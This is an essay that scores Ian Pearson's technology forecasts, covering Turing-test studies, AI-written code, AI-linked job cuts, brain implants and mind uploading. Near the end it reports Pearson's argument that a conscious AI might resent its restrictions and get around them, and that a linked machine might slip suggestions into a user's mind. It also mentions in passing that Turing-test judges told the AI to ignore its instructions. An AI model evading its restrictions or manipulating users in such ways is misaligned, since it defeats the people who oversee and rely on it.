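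Recent forecasters have mostly made the opposite mistake from Pearson's, expecting too little progress. In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of AI predictions and found that nearly everyone had done this. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, were among the least accurate, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054.

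"Nearly everyone" may be too strong for short-range forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath in 2025 was 40% and the result was 40.7%, although forecasters were 20 points too low on a hacking benchmark. Still, the same assumption can produce both kinds of error. Progress towards general ability was slow until about 2020 and then fast, so someone who assumes steady progress will predict dates that are too early at first and too late afterwards.

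### Chatbots that pass for people

The boldest of the short-range AI entries was for 2006–2010: chatbots that 95% of the population could not tell from people. Nothing available in 2010 came close. As late as 2023, GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7% of online games with its best prompt, while real people managed 66%, according to Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*

In that experiment, each judge talked to one partner at a time. Alan Turing's original game is harder for the machine because the judge questions a person and a machine together and must decide which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran this version with 126 students and 158 paid online participants. They analysed 1,023 games, each with a five-minute limit.

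Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, so they found it more convincing than the actual people. Meta's LLaMa-3.1 reached 56%. Both models had instructions to play a shy young person who used slang and knew internet culture. With only a basic prompt, GPT-4.5 fell to 36% and LLaMa to 38%. ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, won 23% of its games, so fooling some judges is not much of an achievement. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explained that the models had won by making the kinds of mistakes people make.

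Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 15-minute conversations. GPT-5 won 59% of those games and LLaMa 56%.

The forecast's 95% figure gives a rough threshold. If 95% of judges could only guess and the other 5% were always right, judges would be correct 52.5% of the time and the machine would win 47.5%. All the models with a persona beat that figure overall. But their win rates are averages across judges, and each judge faced a given type of AI only once, so the results don't establish what share of people could reliably spot a machine. Judges did best when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its instructions, which suggests that practised questioners might do better.

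Other tests gave similar results. In a Finnish experiment, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges ended with 17 correct verdicts, 16 wrong and three undecided, although the researchers had expected Finnish language and culture to make the model easier to identify. AI did less well in an earlier game of two-minute chats with more than 1.5 million players. *Who are you?* (2026) reports that players chatting with a bot guessed correctly 60% of the time. The prediction is best scored as met about 14 years late, and only for short text conversations.

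### Software

The timeline had two entries on programming for 2013–2017, and neither came true in that period. Programmers in 2017 had tools that completed a line or found a bug, but they still wrote nearly all their code themselves. GitHub released the first widely used AI coding assistant, Copilot, as a preview in 2021. Researchers at the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna estimated that AI wrote around 30% of the Python functions that American programmers posted on GitHub at the end of 2024.

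By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. That code trains and runs their models, so "computers that write most of their own software" is a reasonable description, though about nine years late. "Most software written by machine" is a broader claim. AI may now write more than half of all new code, but banks, governments and factories still depend on programs people wrote over decades. A grader who counts only new code could change the verdict to late without changing the hit rate.

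### Jobs

Pearson's own forecast about work was much stronger than the timeline's. He had told Travolution that machines would take over brain work by 2015. He expected them to do it for free, which would make desk workers redundant and leave people a "care" economy of hands-on work such as hairdressing, physiotherapy and teaching children.

Nothing like that had happened by 2015 or has happened since. Employers do now name AI as a reason for cutting jobs, and the American outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas has counted those announced cuts since 2023. It counted 12,742 in 2024 and 54,836 in 2025, according to IANS's *AI becomes top cause of US job cuts in 2026* (2026). In the first 11 months of 2026 it counted 142,393, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). That is 21% of all the job cuts employers announced in those months.

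The monthly figures vary widely. AI was the most common stated reason for job cuts for three months in a row that spring (Revell, 2026, *AI remains top reason for US job cuts for third straight month*), and it accounted for nearly 40% of the cuts in May. Its share then fell before rising again to 28% in November. By then, the companies blaming AI included insurers and consumer goods makers as well as technology firms, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

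Employers chose the reasons they gave for these cuts, and "we are adopting AI" sounds better to investors than "sales are weak". The cuts were also fewer than one job in a thousand in an American workforce of roughly 160 million. Total announced cuts were 41% lower than in the same months of 2025 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*), and hiring plans were up. Pearson had predicted that desk workers would be redundant by 2015, but unemployment was 4.1% in October 2026.

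## Have brain links and mind uploading kept to his dates?

Pearson expected people to soon catch up with the machines by connecting their brains to computers and eventually moving their minds into them. Both forecasts depend on the brain–computer interface, a device that carries signals from the nervous system to a computer or back.

### The dates moved in both directions

The last item on Cochrane and Pearson's January 1995 list was a direct link between computer and brain, which they expected to be in development by 2025. In May of that year, Connor (1995) reported a forecast in *The ultimate PC* that scientists would start developing such links by 2020. He credited it to Cochrane alone, so it does not belong in Pearson's record.

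BT's next calendar added a date for controlling computers by thought. The AFCEA article about it says BT compiled the earlier list "five years ago", which suggests a date of 1999 or 2000. The AFCEA article mentions only Cochrane, but Pearson probably worked on the calendar too, because a press article reprinted by the language-learning site Tingclass credits him with a "millennium technology calendar" drawn from the work of hundreds of researchers. In the press article, he called links to the nervous system the start of a process leading to "a fully electronic human" before the end of the 21st century.

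| List | Thought recognition as everyday input | Direct brain link | Artificial brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane and Pearson, January 1995 | No date | In development by 2025 | 10,000 cells, in development by 2025 |
| BT calendar, about 1999 | 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| 2005 timeline | 2016–2020 | 2020s | 2040s |
| Pearson alone, February 2015 | No date | 2040–2045 "or even later" | No date |

Neild and Pearson thus brought thought recognition forward by at least five years and the full link by at least one. They delayed two related entries from 2025 to the 2030s: artificial peripheral nerves and an interface to a smart computer that would make learning unnecessary. The 2015 date comes from *Benign AI*, Pearson's post for the Lifeboat Foundation, and is at least ten years after the end of the timeline's window.

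### Eight entries whose windows have closed

The 2005 timeline has many entries on implants and brain signals. The eight below range from laboratory feats to everyday products. As before, anything already true in August 2005 doesn't count.

| Entry | Window | Score | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control of insects by neural implants | 2006–2010 | Already true | Researchers in Tokyo steered cockroaches through electrodes in their antennae in 1997 |
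| Artificial senses, with sensors stimulating nerves directly | 2011–2015 | Already true | Cochlear implants did this for decades before 2005 |
| Electronic brain stimulation as a recreational substitute for drugs | 2011–2015 | Not happened | A few headsets went on sale, but drug users did not switch |
| Computer link to biological sense organs | 2013–2017 | Already true | A cochlear implant connects a sound processor to the inner ear |
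| Sensory implants for sensing things in cyberspace | 2013–2017 | Not happened | Only a few artists and hobbyists tried anything similar |
| Thought recognition as everyday input | 2016–2020 | Not happened | People still typed, tapped and spoke |
| "Dream link technology" | 2016–2020 | Cannot be scored | The editors never explained the term |
| Emotion control chips used to control criminals | 2016–2020 | Not happened | No justice system used them |

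The strict score is zero out of four. The insect entry is the most debatable. In 2009, engineers at the University of California, Berkeley, steered flying beetles by radio through electrodes in the beetles' brains and flight muscles. A grader who doesn't count an electrode in an antenna as a neural implant would mark that entry on time, making the score one out of five.

The two entries on senses would have been better forecasts if they had specified sight. Future Agenda's *Enhanced performance* (2018) notes that the American firm Second Sight won approval in 2013 for an implant that sends images from a camera to a chip on the retina. It also describes retinal implants as giving sharp, full-colour pictures, which greatly overstated their quality. Second Sight's device had 60 electrodes, and its users saw patches of light that helped them find a doorway or a large letter.

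The thought recognition prediction was the most clearly worded, because a laboratory demonstration would not count as "everyday" use. At the start of the window, the World Economic Forum (2016) compared brain science to the brick-sized mobile phones of the 1980s and described the equipment as bulky, expensive and unfit for everyday use. In April 2020, as the window was closing, Ericsson said headsets had not solved the problem because sensors outside the skull pick up such weak signals that users need a lot of repetition and practice. Facebook announced in 2017 that it would let people type 100 words a minute by thought, but it gave up on the headset in 2021.

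The other entries failed less clearly. In 2015 Thync sold a wearable device that sent small currents through the skin of the head and neck, which the company promised would bring calm or energy. The artist Moon Ribas had an implant that vibrated when online instruments recorded an earthquake. In 2021 researchers reported that some sleepers could answer simple sums from inside a dream by moving their eyes. A grader who accepted all three cases and gave credit for what existed in 2005 could score the list at six out of eight, but would still have to mark thought recognition and the criminals' chips wrong. Elon University's *Forward 150* described the chips as devices that could "cure" psychopaths, but doctors have tested emotion-related brain implants mainly on consenting patients with severe psychiatric illness.

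Pearson made a similar short-range forecast on his own in February 2016. Maxim's *Meet the Man Who Sees Networked Brains, Virtual Immortality, and Endless Orgasms* quoted him on "active skin", tiny electronic capsules that would connect to nerves and let people record and replay sensations. He called it "more 2020 technology than 2050 technology". Active skin did not exist in 2020, and nobody sells it now.

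### How an implant turns brain signals into words

Neurons communicate through brief electrical pulses called spikes. A surgeon places electrodes on or in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Each electrode picks up the activity of nearby neurons. A chip amplifies the signals and counts the spikes in short intervals, often about a fiftieth of a second long.

The computer then has to learn what the counts mean. The user tries to move a hand towards targets on a screen, even if the hand is paralysed, while the system records the spikes. A simple decoder fits an equation such as

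v<sub>t</sub> = a·v<sub>t−1</sub> + W·r<sub>t</sub>

where r<sub>t</sub> is the list of spike counts at time t and v<sub>t</sub> is the cursor's velocity. The weights in W determine how much a spike on each electrode changes the cursor's speed in each direction, and the first term keeps the motion smooth. The signals drift from day to day, so the system has to adjust the weights.

Decoding speech takes one more stage. The user tries to speak, and a neural network estimates which speech sound the brain is trying to produce at each moment. A language model then picks the most likely words from those estimates. The implant reads attempted movements of the lips, tongue and jaw, so "thought recognition" overstates what it does. A Stanford group came closer to thought recognition in 2025 by decoding sentences that paralysed volunteers only imagined saying, with up to 74% accuracy.

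### Where brain implants stand

Few people have these implants. A 2024 review of clinical trials counted 67 people with implanted interfaces for controlling computers or other devices. Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, said in January 2026 that it had 21 people in its trials. With the other American and Chinese trials, the total was probably between 100 and 200. An October 2026 update on Richard van Hooijdonk's blog, which tracks bionic devices, still referred to Neuralink's human trials.

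Brain links have improved faster than their number of users has grown. In 2023 a Stanford system decoded attempted speech at 62 words a minute but got about one word in four wrong with a 125,000-word vocabulary. A year later, a team at the University of California, Davis, reduced the error rate to one word in 40 for a man with motor neurone disease, using 256 electrodes. He communicated at about 32 words a minute, compared with roughly 150 in ordinary conversation. Neuralink's first user could control a cursor almost as well as a practised mouse user.

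Sending information into the brain is much harder. Well over 100,000 people have deep brain stimulators, which treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease, but these deliver a repetitive pulse that carries no message. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh gave a paralysed man a sense of touch by stimulating his brain when a robotic hand met an object, which roughly halved the time he took to move things. Experimental implants in the visual cortex have let blind volunteers make out simple shapes.

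Regulators have begun to allow some devices to be used outside the laboratory. In 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared a thin electrode film from Precision Neuroscience for up to 30 days of use. In March 2026 China's regulator approved NEO, an implant that helps people with spinal injuries grasp objects with a powered glove. Neither approval covers healthy people who want a faster way to use a computer.

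The 2005 timeline lists a "full direct brain link" by the end of 2029, so the prediction is not yet due. The timeline does not define "full". The Pittsburgh implant already qualifies if any two-way connection is enough, but the word should mean more than that. Pearson's 2015 post offers a standard, which is that people should have "direct mental access" to intelligence at least equal to that of AI. Such a link would have to read ideas as well as attempted movements, and return answers in a form the brain could use. Neuralink's implant has about 1,000 electrodes, while the brain has 86 billion neurons.

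Three years is almost certainly too short to close that gap. Second Sight's retinal implant, which does a far simpler job, took about six years to get from its first trials to American approval. AI may speed up the design of implants and decoders, but doctors still have to operate on volunteers and then watch for infection, scarring and failing electrodes for years.

Pearson also told Maxim that the link "definitely will not be opening up your head and sticking a chip in it". Instead, an injection would send tiny particles through the bloodstream to the neurons. The implants with the best results so far all needed a hole in the skull. But MIT researchers reported in 2025 that they had injected mice with microscopic devices, attached to living cells, that travelled through the blood and settled in the brain. The devices could stimulate neurons but not read their signals. Pearson's idea is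 more plausible than it sounded in 2016, but still far from a working link for people.

### Uploading: 2050, for twenty years

Mind uploading means copying or moving a person's mind into a computer so that it continues there. In May 2005, Pearson told the Observer that this would be feasible by 2050 for the rich, while the poor would "probably have to wait until 2075 or 2080 when it's routine", according to AFP. But three months later, the 2005 timeline listed an "immortality chip" that lets people move into cyberspace as a wild card, with an earliest date of 2075.

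Pearson's 2050 date for mind uploading is not yet due and, unlike his date for conscious computers, has not moved back. In a 2018 blog post, he predicted that 99% of a person's mind would be running on external computers "by around 2050", as quoted in Robotics & Automation News' *You too can become a robot and live forever* (2018). According to Fox News' *Eternal life on the horizon?*, he added that some people might have to wait until 2060 or later for an affordable android body. The 2050 date was still being quoted in June 2025, in the Jamaica Gleaner's *Futurologist says the rich and famous could live forever by 2050* (2025).

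Pearson's method did change. The usual proposal is to scan a brain in enough detail to rebuild it in software. Most versions require preserving the brain, slicing it thinly and photographing the slices with electron microscopes, which destroys it. In 2018 Pearson instead described a gradual process in which a person would add computing power through a brain link and rely on it more each year. When the body died, most of the mind would already be outside it, so there would be nothing left to upload.

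His version is meant to avoid the well-known objection that a copy of a person is a different person. If a scan left the original unharmed, there would be two people with the same memories, and the original would still die. Destroying the original during the scan doesn't change what the copy is. Some philosophers, following Derek Parfit, reply that what matters in survival is the continuation of memories and character, so a good copy may be as good as staying alive. Gradual extension seems to avoid the dispute because there is never a moment when one person stops and another starts.

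But the 99% figure isn't enough to support Pearson's claim. Adding external computers could bring their share of the processing to 99% without a single childhood memory leaving the brain. Anything stored only in the brain would be lost when it died. To prevent that, the external system would first have to copy the brain's contents, even if it did so gradually.

Pearson's theory that no digital neural network can be conscious is also hard to reconcile with his expectation that minds would run on servers owned by Amazon, Google or a successor. Those servers are digital today. Unless the companies switched to analogue machines, the person who attended their own funeral in an android body would, by his theory, feel nothing. Pearson worried more about the contract, warning that the small print might make the mind a "corporate asset".

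Brain mapping gives a rough measure of progress on the scanning route. Researchers finished a wiring diagram of the 302 neurons in the worm *C. elegans* in 1986. In 2024 the FlyWire project published one for an adult fruit fly, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. In 2025 another group mapped a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. The human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's.

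From worm to fly, the largest complete map doubled about every four years and four months. Getting from the fly to a human by 2050 would require a doubling about every 16 months, more than three times as fast. The trend rests on only two maps, and future mapping may go faster because AI now does much of the work of tracing neurons. Even so, 2050 looks optimistic for a first human map, and even more so for a mind-uploading service for the rich.

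A brain map also does not reproduce a mind, because it shows which neurons connect but much less about how strongly they affect each other or how they change with learning. Simulations can be far larger than the maps. A group at Fudan University in Shanghai has simulated 86 billion simplified neurons, as many as a human brain has, but it estimated the connections from brain scans, so the model contains nobody's memories. On a much smaller scale, a simulation based on the fly's actual wiring correctly predicted which neurons respond to certain tastes.

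### Replacing 98% of the body by 2025

Around 2015 Pearson predicted that 98% of the human body would be replaceable by 2025. The figure's meaning depends on whether one counts organs, functions or weight. The brain is about 2% of an adult's weight, so he may have meant everything except the brain.

That had not happened by the end of 2025. Surgeons could replace joints, limbs, heart valves and, usually as a stopgap before a transplant, whole hearts. Richard van Hooijdonk also lists the iLet "bionic pancreas", but it is a wearable insulin pump system that leaves the pancreas in place. Patients had no permanent artificial liver, gut or lungs, and no artificial muscles that could replace their own throughout the body. Smithsonian Magazine had described working prototypes of an artificial spleen, pancreas and lungs, and Pearson may have assumed that prototypes like these would reach patients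 within a decade. Counting donor organs would raise the percentage considerably, but transplants were already common when he made the forecast, so it is best scored as not happened.

### The link before the superhuman machine

One reason Pearson wanted brain links was safety. In *Benign AI* he argued that people can trick a simple AI into causing harm, while a conscious one might resent its restrictions and find a way around them. He compared building a conscious AI to raising a child, whose parents can encourage good values but can't guarantee them. If an AI turned hostile, humans would need a "big stick", by which he meant a full direct brain link that made them at least as intelligent as the machine. He expected the link in 2040–2045 or later and advised against building superhuman AI until after 2050.

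The year after that post, Pearson thought computers might become conscious by 2025, at least 15 years before the brain link, which is the less safe order. His 2005 timeline put the link first, with a full link in the 2020s and mentally superior robots in the 2030s.

AI has moved much faster than brain links. More than a billion people use AI, while brain implants help perhaps a couple of hundred people to type, speak or move a cursor. If developers had to wait for a full brain link before building superhuman AI, they would need to stop well short of it for decades, and Pearson did not explain how competing companies and governments would agree to that.

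Others have made the same case for brain links. Musk has said he founded Neuralink partly to help people keep up with AI, and the AI researcher Trent McConaghy argues in *The Rise of Brain Computer Interfaces (BCI)* that joining with computers could make people 1,000 times smarter. This hope is reasonable if the added intelligence stays under the user's control. But a link that could put a machine's answers into someone's mind could also carry a hostile machine's suggestions, and the user might not be able to tell them from their own thoughts.
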